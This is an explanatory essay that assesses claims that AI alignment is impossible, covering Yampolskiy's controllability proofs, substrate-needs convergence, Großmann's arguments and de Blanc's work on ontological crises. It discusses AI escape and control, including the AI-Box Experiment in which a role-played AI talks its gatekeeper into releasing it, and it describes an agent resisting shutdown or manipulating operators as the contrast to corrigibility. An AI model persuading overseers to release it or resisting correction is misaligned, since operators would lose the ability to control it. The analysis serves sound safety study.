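# Proved Impossible or Merely Unsolved? Judging Impossibility Claims About AI Alignment

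## Two meanings of "impossible" and the three problems in dispute

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how hard it is, and some writers hold that part or all of it is impossible. Such a claim may rest on a mathematical proof, on years of failed attempts, or only on the speaker's inability to think of a method. These grounds support very different conclusions about what to do next, but people use the word "impossible" for all of them.

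*On Doing the Impossible* (Yudkowsky, 2008) offers one way to sort the claims by distinguishing two uses of the word "impossible". Some people meant a "mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms", while others meant "I can't see any way to do that". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and in 2022 published a much-discussed list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, was writing about other people in AI who called problems impossible that looked solvable to him. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later used this distinction in his own case that humans cannot control advanced AI.

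Yudkowsky admitted that he had never used "impossible" to mean proved impossible. *On Doing the Impossible*, in the edited version on Read the Sequences, a website of his collected essays, gives examples from his career. In 1998 he told a prospective funder that self-improving AI would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years. A year or two later he thought a small organisation could make a start with open-source software, a plan he adds was entirely wrong. He had also left two problems off his list because he thought they were impossible. One was understanding intelligence precisely, and the other was building Friendly AI, his name for a benevolent machine, whose design features he had tried to describe in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He later put both problems back on the list, and he now rated Friendly AI as only extremely difficult.

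He thinks a newcomer to a field can't come up with a method and mistakes his own ignorance for a fact about the problem. People who believe a thing is impossible then don't try it, so they never learn enough to find out otherwise. Proving that something is impossible requires a good understanding of the field. Physicists can prove that no collection of gears will run for ever because they understand gears. The career history is weak evidence, since it is one man's recollection, and he had not solved Friendly AI when he moved it from "impossible" to "extremely difficult". But there are cases outside his own life, such as public-key encryption, which one commenter under the essay suggested. It sounds impossible when described plainly, because anyone may read the coded message and know how the sender encoded it, yet only the intended reader can decode it.

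Two days later Yudkowsky published a sequel, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, which runs the two meanings together. It is mostly about the frame of mind in which to attack a problem that looks hopeless. Its main example is a game he called the AI-Box Experiment. He played an AI confined to a computer, and the other player, the gatekeeper, won some money by refusing to let it out. The first two gatekeepers were sure beforehand that no words could persuade them. He won both games, then won one and lost two of a further three at higher stakes. He has kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge how he won, but the wins show that a persuasive argument could exist even when the gatekeeper couldn't imagine one.

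He then writes that Friendly AI is "not truly impossible", though it may be beyond humans, or beyond him in particular, and he declines to put a probability on it. In the next paragraph he declares that building a Friendly AI is impossible. He uses this declaration against other people's proposals, such as keeping an AI in a box, or making a community of AIs safe as a whole when no single member is trustworthy. He says that describing the specific flaws in each would be a long story, but the general rule is that "you can't do it because Friendly AI is impossible".

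This is defensible as a rule of thumb. Yudkowsky says he is suspicious of solutions that seem to take only an ordinary effort, and if a problem has baffled capable people for years, a quick answer has probably left something out. That is a good reason to examine a proposal closely, but it can't show that the proposal fails. A mathematician who is sent a method for trisecting angles with compass and straightedge can throw it away unread, because a theorem guarantees that it contains a mistake. Yudkowsky's rule has the same form, but he had conceded a few lines earlier that he had no such guarantee. A commenter on his first essay had asked him to put "impossible" in quotation marks where he meant the weaker sense, and the request looks wise in hindsight.

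*Impossibility*, an entry by Zack M. Davis and others on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts both essays, gives the same warning without the paradox. It divides provable impossibilities into two kinds. A square circle is logically impossible. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible according to the best current model of the world, because it involves no contradiction in itself but would break the laws of thermodynamics. Very hard problems belong in neither group. Without a proof, a person can't be confident of not having missed something "that a greater intelligence would spot in an instant".

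### From theorems to missed deadlines

The kind of proof Yudkowsky had in mind is a no-go theorem, which shows that nothing can satisfy a stated list of requirements under stated assumptions. Angle trisection is the classic example. Greek geometers wanted a method for dividing any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists.

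His proof turns the geometry into algebra. Each step with compass and straightedge amounts, at most, to taking a square root. It follows that any length that a geometer can construct from a unit length is the root of a polynomial with rational coefficients that does not factor and whose degree is a power of two: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Now take an angle of 60°. To trisect it is to construct an angle of 20°, which comes to the same thing as constructing a length of cos 20°. The triple-angle formula is

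cos 3θ = 4 cos³θ − 3 cos θ.

Let θ = 20° and x = cos 20°. Since cos 60° = 1/2, the triple-angle formula becomes 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. If this cubic factored over the rational numbers, it would have a rational root, but the only candidates are ±1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and ±1/8, and none of them is a root. So cos 20° has degree 3, which is not a power of two, and it cannot be constructed with compass and straightedge.

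The theorem rules out only an exact method for trisecting every angle with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Some angles can be trisected with these tools, such as a right angle, because a 30° angle is constructible. A geometer can also get as close as he likes to a third of any angle in a finite number of steps by bisecting repeatedly, since one third equals 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on. With two marks on the straightedge, he can trisect any angle exactly, by a method that goes back to Archimedes.

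Let B be the vertex of the angle, and let the ruler's two marks be one unit apart. Draw a circle of radius one unit round B, cutting one arm of the angle at A, and extend the other arm backwards past B. Then slide the ruler until its edge passes through A, one mark lies on the circle at a point C, and the other mark lies on the extended line at a point D. The angle at D is one third of the original, because CD, CB and BA are all one unit long, so triangles BCD and ABC are isosceles. If the angle at D is b, the angles at C and A in triangle ABC are both 2b, and the original angle is 2b + b = 3b.

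The marked ruler doesn't contradict Wantzel's theorem, because it lifts a restriction that the theorem assumes. It also supports the remark in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* that someone who can state exactly why a thing is impossible is often close to a solution. Wantzel's proof shows that the obstacle is the restriction to square roots, which a tool that can solve cubic equations overcomes.

An open problem is a problem with no accepted solution and no proof that none exists. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. At the end of 2025, nobody had proved it, found an exception, or shown that it could not be proved. Examples of open problems now need a date because Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported in November 2026 that mathematicians using AI had solved hundreds of long-standing ones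 since September.

The largest of these was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. In May, Howlett (2026) wrote in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* that the problem was so intimidating that hardly anyone worked on it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, and according to Hindustan Times two independent groups confirmed it within a day. For 167 years nobody could see how to prove the hypothesis, but that was never evidence that no proof existed.

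The same case also shows that a person may have good grounds, short of a proof, for believing that something can't happen. The hypothesis is itself an impossibility claim, since it amounts to saying that certain exceptions can't occur. Mathematicians built a great deal of work on the assumption that it was true long before anyone could prove it, and they were right. The wiki entry by Davis and others therefore goes a little far. Grounds short of a proof do have to be named and weighed, which nobody needs to do with a theorem once its assumptions hold.

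Many claims about alignment fall somewhere between a proof of impossibility, like Wantzel's theorem, and a plain lack of ideas. The most common case is the failed construction, a particular proposed solution that someone has shown to miss a requirement. Amateurs have produced many failed trisections, some of which use a forbidden tool and some of which give only a good approximation. Number Theory and Physics Archive's *Proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* lists a number of attempts at that problem, including the "simple proof" that the eminent mathematical physicist Michael Atiyah presented in Heidelberg in 2018, to a mostly sceptical reception. A refuted trisection looks much like a refuted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although only trisection has been proved impossible.

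A problem may also have a solution that people are unable to find. Calling a problem too hard for humans is a claim about humans and the tools they have at the time. Yudkowsky had this meaning in mind when he wondered whether Friendly AI was "humanly impossible". In Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, Brian Conrey, a specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, doubted that "any human was about to find this", though he had seen only Alpöge's remarks and no manuscript. He also expected simpler proofs to turn up, so even here it is hard to say where human ability ends.

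Other problems could be solved, but won't be solved in time. Alignment may have a deadline. *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2011) describes the worry that a self-improving AI could grow too powerful for humans to stop, and the proposal to give it human goals before then. A good method that arrived a year after the machine would probably be useless, so missing the deadline can be as bad as learning that alignment is provably impossible. But the claim that alignment won't be solved in time depends on forecasts of how fast the research will go and when the powerful machine will come. More time would help, whereas no amount of time would make it possible to trisect a 60° angle with compass and straightedge.

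### Expected utility

Much of the theoretical argument about alignment concerns an idealised agent, and two definitions are needed to follow it. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. In symbols, the expected utility of an action a is

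EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is its utility.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. It rates staying dry without carrying an umbrella at 10, staying dry while carrying one at 8, and getting wet at 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 8, so the agent takes it. If the chance of rain falls to 10%, leaving it has an expected utility of 9, so the agent leaves it at home. The definition doesn't require the agent to be selfish or sensible. A utility function can rate outcomes by how well other people fare, or by the number of umbrellas in the world.

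### Ontological crises, corrigibility and value specification

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its world-model with a better one, but its goal still refers to the terms of the old one. An ontology here is the list of things that exist according to a model. A child who has been good all year to please Father Christmas faces a small version of this crisis when she learns that her parents buy the presents. She might decide to please her parents, go on being good for its own sake, or stop trying to be good, and her original goal doesn't settle which. A machine could face the same difficulty more literally. Suppose its designers defined its utility function over the outcomes in an early model of physics, and it then adopts a model with different basic objects. The function assigns no number to anything the machine now predicts, so the machine can't calculate an expected utility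 until somebody, or some procedure, translates the old goal into the new terms.

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down, without resisting, manipulating them or seeking shutdown. If a client calls a corrigible builder to stop work on a half-finished garden wall, he puts down his tools, even if he is sure the wall would have been a good one. He doesn't switch off his phone to avoid the call, invent a safety rule that obliges him to finish, or lay the bricks crooked so that the client will send him home early on full pay. An agent that tries to get itself switched off is no more use to its operators than one that resists shutdown. An expected-utility maximiser evaluates shutdown by its consequences, as it does any other event, and the difficulty is to choose a utility function that gives the agent no reason either to prevent shutdown or to cause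 it.

Value specification is the task of stating or teaching what humans want precisely enough for a machine to act on it. Suppose a parent asks a new cleaner to clear the kitchen table and comes home to find a child's drawings in the recycling. The cleaner followed the instruction, but the parent hadn't thought to say that the drawings should be kept. Most human helpers fill gaps like this from shared experience, which a machine may lack. Muehlhauser and Helm regard specification as the hard part of the plan to give an AI human goals in advance. A designer can try to write the goals down, as a utility function or a set of rules, or can let the machine infer them from examples of what people do and approve of. The task ranges from specifying one family's wishes about one table to specifying everything that humans care about.

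## Finding out what an impossibility claim asserts

Someone who says that alignment is impossible might mean alignment on a single task, such as cleaning a kitchen table, or alignment with everything humans care about. The first step in judging the claim is therefore to restate it so that it specifies what cannot be done, by whom, for which systems, with what certainty, and on what proof.

Wantzel proved that a 60° angle cannot be trisected exactly with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The everyday version, "you can't trisect an angle", is false because it leaves out the tools, the particular angle and the word "exactly".

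People usually state claims about AI in everyday language. "We cannot control advanced AI" could mean that nobody could ever build a controllable system, that some of the systems people might build would escape control, or that AI companies won't learn to control theirs in time. One badly designed system would be enough to prove the second claim, but it wouldn't rule out a better design.

### An order that nobody can obey

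In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) quotes Yudkowsky's two uses of "impossible" and says he will try to establish the kind that comes with a proof. He asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and his answers vary in strength. In the abstract, he writes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". In the section with the proof, he claims that nobody can have safety and control together "with 100% certainty". In the conclusion, he writes of a safe superintelligence that "no such design is possible; it doesn't exist". Yet near the start he writes that nobody knows the status of the problem with any confidence, and that some types of control are probably possible in certain situations.

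The claim that AI alignment cannot be guaranteed is very different from the claim that aligned AI cannot exist. No locksmith can guarantee that a lock will keep out every burglar, but that doesn't mean locks don't exist.

Yampolskiy also limits the claim to a superintelligence that improves itself. He picks it because it is the hardest case, so a method that worked there should also work on easier ones. That is reasonable, but failure in the hardest case would be little evidence of failure in easier ones. He leaves those to future work, and he agrees that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

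He distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and drives to the gym because a workout would do the passenger good.

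Yampolskiy sets out to prove that none of the four gives both safety and control. His argument against explicit control uses the one-word order "Disobey!" The AI violates this order whether it obeys or disobeys, so he argues that it is uncontrolled. He models the argument on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false".

The exact wording matters because "Disobey!" doesn't specify which order to disobey. A footnote offers "disobey me" and "disobey my orders" as longer versions. If the passenger says "stop the car" and then "disobey my last order", the car can obey the second order by driving on, without any paradox. If he instead says "disobey all my orders", and means to include that one, the car can't carry it out, because doing so would be obeying an order. But the car can disobey it without contradiction by obeying another order, such as the one to stop. "Disobey all my orders" therefore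 belongs with the orders that Yampolskiy sets aside because they merely can't be fulfilled, such as "draw a four-sided triangle".

Only "disobey this very order" produces the full paradox. We can think of an order as a rule that sorts possible actions into those that carry it out and those that don't. An action would carry out "disobey this very order" exactly when it didn't, and no rule can sort actions that way, so the words have the grammar of an order but don't give one.

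The proof shows only that no system can obey everything that a person could phrase as an order. This is equally true of a butler. Because the proof makes no use of intelligence, it can't show that a superintelligence would be harder to control than a butler. It also doesn't apply to a machine that accepts only "stop" and "go". People who worry about control mostly want an AI to obey certain orders, above all the order to stop. Yampolskiy had already rejected explicit control as undesirable, since literal obedience to ambiguous or foolish orders is dangerous.

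Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is aimed at Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". He argues that present humanity would reject the values of its improved descendant, so the AI would have to force those values on people or remodel people until they agreed. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, because otherwise it would not be much use. But a doctor can want exactly what her patient wants, to get well, and be useful because she knows more medicine. The worry that people who knew more would want things they now find appalling is real, but it concerns one proposal, and he doesn't show that every form of delegation has the same fault.

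He gives implicit and aligned control much less attention. He treats them as compromises between the two extremes and draws curves on which control falls as capability rises, but doesn't derive the curves from anything.

His better argument concerns human orders. If people have the final say, some will order harmful things. If the machine refuses, they lose some control, and if it complies, it isn't safe. The two requirements do conflict if "control" means that the machine obeys every order and "safety" means that no harm ever follows. Drivers face the same conflict with automatic brakes, and most accept it. Whether a superintelligence must be 100% safe is a separate dispute.

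Yampolskiy quotes a stricter standard from Yudkowsky. An impossibility proof would have to show that an AI can't rewrite itself many times and keep its aims knowably stable, even if its makers accept a low total chance of failure. Proving that a low chance of failure is unachievable takes a far stronger theorem than proving that certainty of success is.

### A list of 44 results

Yampolskiy supplements the paradox with limiting results and opinions from thirteen fields, including theorems from ethics that Peter Eckersley had applied to AI objectives. He argues that if controlling AI requires solving an unsolvable problem, then controlling AI is impossible too. The logic is sound, but he needs to show that control requires solving such a problem, and he mostly offers quotations instead.

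Rice's theorem, for example, is roughly that no general procedure can test every possible program for an interesting property of its behaviour, such as safety. Yampolskiy accepts the usual reply, that engineers can design a particular program to be safe and needn't test arbitrary ones, but he argues that they won't. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference draws some 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, which suggests a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers build the first general AI. Even if they are ten times as productive as everyone else, their chance is at most 9%, which leaves a 91% chance of an arbitrary AI. Whether or not this is a good forecast, it is based on conference attendance and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

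A year earlier, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) published a table of such results in *Impossibility Results in AI*, with a column for whether each is proven. Of its 44 entries, 31 have a plain "yes", though a few carry conditions. Five count as not rigorous, seven as unproven, and one has a mixed verdict.

The theorems include Rice's theorem, Arrow's theorem on voting, and Löb's theorem, which is, informally, that a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness. Some hold only under strong conditions. For example, under the law of requisite variety, a controller's complexity limits what it can do, and the table lists this law as proven "under perfect information and infinite speed".

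Other entries are informal arguments. One is that humans can't predict a superhuman AI, because a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions himself. He would then be just as intelligent as the AI, which contradicts the definition of "superhuman". Brcic and Yampolskiy class this argument as not rigorous and question the definition. The argument also doesn't show that humans can't predict outcomes, which matter more for safety than individual decisions. A weak chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves, but he can predict quite confidently that the grandmaster will beat him. Another entry, on unexplainability, is that nobody can give a fully accurate and comprehensible explanation of some AI decisions. This depends on treating an explanation as a proof, and few people outside mathematics use the word that way.

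The table also includes conjectures, rules of thumb and philosophical positions. One entry holds that humans can't reliably interrupt an advanced AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy list this claim as unproven, shown only under limited assumptions and still open. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, is an observation about people and institutions. The anti-codifiability thesis in ethics denies that universal rules could let a morally untrained person act rightly in every situation, and philosophers still argue about it. One entry is "just definitions", and another concerns settings where a well-known impossibility theorem fails, so it is a positive result.

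The row "Uncontrollability of AI" cites an earlier version of Yampolskiy's own argument about the four types of control. It is one of the five rows that the table marks as not rigorous, with the note "under degenerate conditions". That is fair, because the proof depends on the order "Disobey!". Anyone who cites dozens of impossibility results against alignment should therefore be ready to name one and show that it applies. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves draw a narrower conclusion, that results of the kind proved by Gödel and Turing rule out 100% guarantees of security.

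### An argument from natural selection

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, argues that advanced AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable whatever goals its designers gave it. His argument, which does not involve paradoxes, is called substrate-needs convergence. The substrate is the material that a machine or organism is made of.

The argument concerns machinery that can maintain and replace all its own parts without human help. Such machinery is a changing population of parts, because hardware wears out and the machines keep learning and copying new code. Each part affects its surroundings in many small ways. If some of these effects happen to help a part survive or get copied, parts like it will become more common, even if no machine intends this.

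Landry then compares what machines and people need. Factories make computer chips at extreme heat and the chips run best in the cold, while human bodies need something close to room temperature all their lives. The surroundings that favour machines would in time become deadly to people. The machinery could try to correct the drift by sensing each change, modelling it, comparing it with a goal and acting. But any system can do this for only a small fraction of its effects, while selection acts on all of them. Landry estimates that the process would destroy whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

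Restated, the claim is that nobody, including the machines, can keep self-sufficient machinery from eventually killing everyone. It covers a wide range of designs and concerns the long run, so an AI company could make a well-behaved system next year without refuting it.

Critics have objected that machines could move elsewhere in the solar system. Defenders answer that the machines that stayed would be enough to endanger people, and that an invasive species doesn't abandon a continent just because some of its members could leave. Critics have also pointed to India, where the Hindu majority has declined to eat cows for thousands of years although it could. Defenders reply that this is a short time in evolution, that cows need roughly the same environment as people do, and that machines would have to show restraint almost without exception. Another objection is that a system that wanted people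 to survive might foresee the danger and build in many independent safeguards. Defenders reply that this works for aircraft, where engineers know fairly well what has to stay safe, but not for machinery that keeps changing how it works.

The most damaging objection is that the result can't follow from the ideas of control and selection alone, because it is easy to describe a simple imaginary world in which a controller keeps selection in check. The result must also depend on facts about the real world, such as how quickly harmful effects build up and how many of them a controller can catch.

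Defenders agree that the question is whether the control available exceeds the control needed, but they don't measure either. Showing that control covers only a small fraction of effects isn't enough, since a gardener controls little of what happens in the soil but can still keep the weeds down. Landry has described how things could go badly wrong over centuries, which deserves study, but he hasn't shown that they must. Some defenders say that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be true, but practical impossibility is a weaker claim and needs its own evidence.

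### What "not solvable" means in a title

Großmann (2026) makes a more careful case in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* than the title suggests. He argues that alignment isn't well defined, that it isn't solvable where someone does define it, and that solving it wouldn't prevent many of the harms of AI. But he concedes that some alignment problems have solutions, namely those with a narrow, precisely stated goal and tight limits on where the system operates.

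Taken literally, that contradicts the title. The two are consistent only if "not solvable" means that no general method can guarantee alignment "across open-ended deployment conditions", which is the position he defends. Someone who sees only the title might conclude that no AI system can reliably do anything its makers want.

Großmann supports his claim partly with theorems on verification, the checking of a system against a formal specification. He says that these are worst-case results and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. The rest of his support is evidence about current methods, such as detectors that did little better than chance against some attacks that plant instructions in the material an AI agent reads. These findings show that particular methods failed, but a better detector might succeed.

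He also answers two objections. One comes from researchers who propose combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to obtain quantitative guarantees. Großmann replies that such guarantees are only as good as the world-model and the specification, and that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a lot to assume. The other objection is that approximate alignment may be good enough. He agrees that it is for many purposes, but a system that fails once in a million uses will still fail about a hundred times in a hundred million.

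Großmann's first argument is that alignment isn't well defined. Suppose an AI in the year 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It would have looked perfectly aligned by the standards of the time. If transformers later did great harm, a critic who judged by consequences could call the same AI misaligned in hindsight. Großmann concludes that anyone assessing alignment should define the target beforehand. The same applies when rewriting a claim that alignment is impossible, since there is nothing to prove until someone has stated what the system is supposed to do.

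Großmann argues that alignment isn't sufficient, because well-behaved systems can do harm together, or once people and institutions react to them. This could be true even if alignment were easy, so it isn't an impossibility claim. He admits that none of the experiments he cites on groups of agents established that each agent was perfectly aligned to begin with.

| Claim | What cannot be done | By whom | For which systems | With what certainty | On what proof |
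|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, the "Disobey!" order | Obey everything a person could phrase as an order | Anyone or anything | Any that take orders in ordinary language | Without exception | A paradox that applies equally to humans |
| Yampolskiy, overall | Keep people both safe and in control | Humans | Self-improving superintelligence | 100% | The paradox, informal arguments and results from other fields |
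| Brcic and Yampolskiy | 44 separate things | Varies | Varies | Varies | 31 proven, 5 not rigorous, 7 unproven, 1 mixed |
| Substrate-needs convergence | Stop machines from making the Earth deadly to humans | Anyone, including the machines | Machinery that maintains and replaces itself | In the long run | An informal argument with an unmeasured premise |
| Großmann | Guarantee that a system meets its target | Developers and verifiers | Complex AI in open-ended use | A general guarantee | Worst-case theorems and evidence about current methods |

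### Who has to prove what

When someone points out that an impossibility claim lacks a proof, the reply is often that nobody has proved the problem solvable either. Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on people who say the problem is solvable, and ideally wants them to produce a working method. He also says it is standard practice in computer science to show that a problem isn't unsolvable before investing in it.

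He has a point that people who assert the alignment problem is solvable owe an argument. He quotes Yudkowsky's opinion that a Friendly AI should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice". He also quotes a researcher named Baumann, who gave a 90% chance of success for a narrow form of alignment and lowered it to 80% after considering other people's views. Baumann offered reasons, but they don't amount to a proof.

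But an optimist's lack of proof doesn't help the pessimist. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky observes that an impossibility claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. Anyone who claims impossibility therefore also has a heavy burden of proof. To say that the question is open, a person only has to give a reason to think that the proofs on both sides fall short.

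Yampolskiy goes further and writes that the only way to disprove his findings definitively is to prove mathematically that AI safety is at least theoretically possible. This is a mistake, because a critic can defeat a proof by finding a gap in it. If "disobey this very order" isn't an order, the argument based on it fails and the question is open again.

The appeal to standard practice is also weak. Researchers often look for a solution and for a proof that none exists at the same time, and they usually learn that a solution exists by finding one. Mathematicians learned that Fermat's Last Theorem had a proof only when Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Requiring researchers to show that alignment is solvable before anyone works on it comes close to requiring them to solve it first.

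The burden of proof shifts to the developer when the question is whether to build a dangerous machine. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, even if nobody has proved that it does harm. Similarly, a company that wants to build a superintelligence should have to show that it can control the system. This is probably the best use of Yampolskiy's complaint. It supports "don't build it yet", which doesn't need an impossibility theorem and is much easier to defend than "nobody can ever build it safely".

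Yampolskiy responds to his own conclusion by asking for more safety research and more money for it, and he wants governments to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. He also quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who advises looking carefully at other kinds of methods when a proof shows that no method of a certain kind can solve a problem. Lipton complains that people who publish such proofs are often careless about which methods the proofs cover.

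## Looking for the theorem: ontological crises

Once a claim specifies what cannot be done, the next step is to look for a proof. People sometimes cite a paper because its title sounds discouraging, so it helps to check whether the paper contains a theorem and, if not, whether anyone has proved one since.

One impossibility claim is that no procedure can carry an agent's goal over from an old model of the world to a better one. If that were a theorem, nobody could give a lasting goal to a machine that keeps learning, unless the goal concerned only the machine's own sensor readings. The obvious place to look for a proof is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which Peter de Blanc wrote at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

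In his version of the crisis, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches from classical to quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic objects and may not appear at all.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal over sensor readings, which remain defined when the agent's theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the room, and an agent whose goal was only a certain reading could hold a match under the thermometer. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent whose designers specify the objects they care about. The agent then looks for matching structures in the model it learns, and if nothing matches, it fails or keeps looking. De Blanc instead tries to translate the goal.

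### The corridor

He works with models that have a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. Each time the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. One table per action, T, gives the probabilities of the moves, and another table, S, gives the probabilities of the readings. The old model has tables T₀ and S₀, and the new one has T₁ and S₁. Both models have the same actions and possible readings.

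The translation is a map φ that takes each state of the new model and gives a probability for each state of the old one. The utility of a new state x is then an average over the old states o that it might correspond to:

U₁(x) = Σ φ(o | x) × U₀(o).

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on what anyone has named the states. If the models are exact copies of each other, φ should match each state with its copy, and if they are nearly copies, φ should come close to doing so. To get such a map he also looks for one in the other direction, here called ψ, and asks each model to imitate the other through the two maps:

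ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀ for every action, and S₀φ ≈ S₁ and S₁ψ ≈ S₀.

Each product is read from right to left. In ψT₀φ, the agent starts from a new state, translates it into old states, predicts the result of an action with the old model, and translates the prediction back. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when a prediction matches the true probabilities and grows as the prediction gets worse. The best pair of maps has the smallest total mismatch.

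De Blanc's example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program started with random maps, improved them gradually, and kept the best result of ten runs.

That result matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle position, which has no counterpart, was split almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give that position 1 and the middle one about 0.5,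 so the agent would still know where to go.

De Blanc reports that translating a state from either model into the other and back nearly recovers it. This is generous, because translating the middle position of the five-position corridor into the old model and back has only a 28% chance of returning the middle position. The old model has only four states, so it can't distinguish all five positions, and anything people might value about the middle one in particular would be lost.

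The map also depends only on what the two models predict, not on why the designers chose the goal. If they wanted the agent at the right-hand end because of a socket three steps from the left wall, it should now stand one step short of the end. De Blanc mentions that position as a possible answer, though a less plausible one. The corridor is an easy case, in which it is fairly obvious what humans would want. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers on the subject for usually picking such cases, and offers one where its author doesn't know what humans would want.

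### Two states that nothing tells apart

A smaller example shows what a real no-go result about ontological crises would look like. It is an illustration, and not a published theorem.

Suppose the old model has two states, A and B, and one action, a button that always switches between them. The new model has states X and Y, and the button also switches between those. The agent's goal is to be in A, so A has a utility of 1 and B has 0. The agent could match A with X and B with Y, or A with Y and B with X. Both matchings reproduce the button's effect perfectly.

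Now consider any rule that uses only these transitions and ignores the names of the states. Let p be the probability it gives to X corresponding to A, and q the probability it gives to Y corresponding to A. Swapping the names X and Y leaves the transition table unchanged, so the rule must still give probability p to the state named X. But that state used to be named Y, and since the rule ignores names, its probability must still be q. Hence p = q. The translated utilities of X and Y are p and q, so the agent no longer cares which state it is in.

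The proof covers every rule of this kind, including rules nobody has thought of, which makes it a no-go theorem. It applies to two of de Blanc's own conditions. If the sensors show the same thing in every state, no rule can both ignore the names and match each state with a single copy. His program would still return a matching, but only because its random starting point led it to one of two equally good answers.

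One sensor reading is enough to remove the difficulty. Suppose a lamp is lit in A and X, and dark in B and Y. Matching A with Y would pair a lit state with a dark one, so A must match X, and the agent knows that it wants X. A slight difference in the transitions would also be enough, for example if the button sometimes jammed in A and X but never in B or Y. The agent's memory would be enough too, if the agent knew that it was in A just before it changed models and was in X according to the new model.

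The theorem therefore has little bearing on agents with sensors and past experience. To generalise it, a pessimist would have to show that two incompatible translations can remain equally good after the agent has used all its evidence.

### What the search finds

De Blanc doesn't try to prove an impossibility theorem. He calls his method "ad-hoc", and says that it works only for one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or when a model is continuous. These are limits of his particular method, and he invites other researchers to work on them.

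In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter was less hopeful, calling the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature" because changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems. That forecast may turn out to be right, but the commenter gave no proof.

Another commenter asked why de Blanc chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on the order in which two distributions are compared. This asymmetry matters less than it seems, because de Blanc adds the divergences in both directions, and the total stays the same if the old and new models swap roles. The commenter is right that de Blanc doesn't explain the choice.

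The later work doesn't seem to contain an impossibility theorem either. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, which Yudkowsky contributed to, describes a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They give the machine infinite computing power but only hypotheses in which atoms are the basic objects.

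When this machine sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. Its simplest explanation would be that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer, and nobody knows what it would do in our world.

This is a failed construction, and the entry treats it as one. It calls attaching the old goal to the new physics an open problem, for which there are not yet "any candidate formulas". That is slightly too strong, since de Blanc had offered a formula for finite-state models, but that formula doesn't cover the move from atoms to quantum fields.

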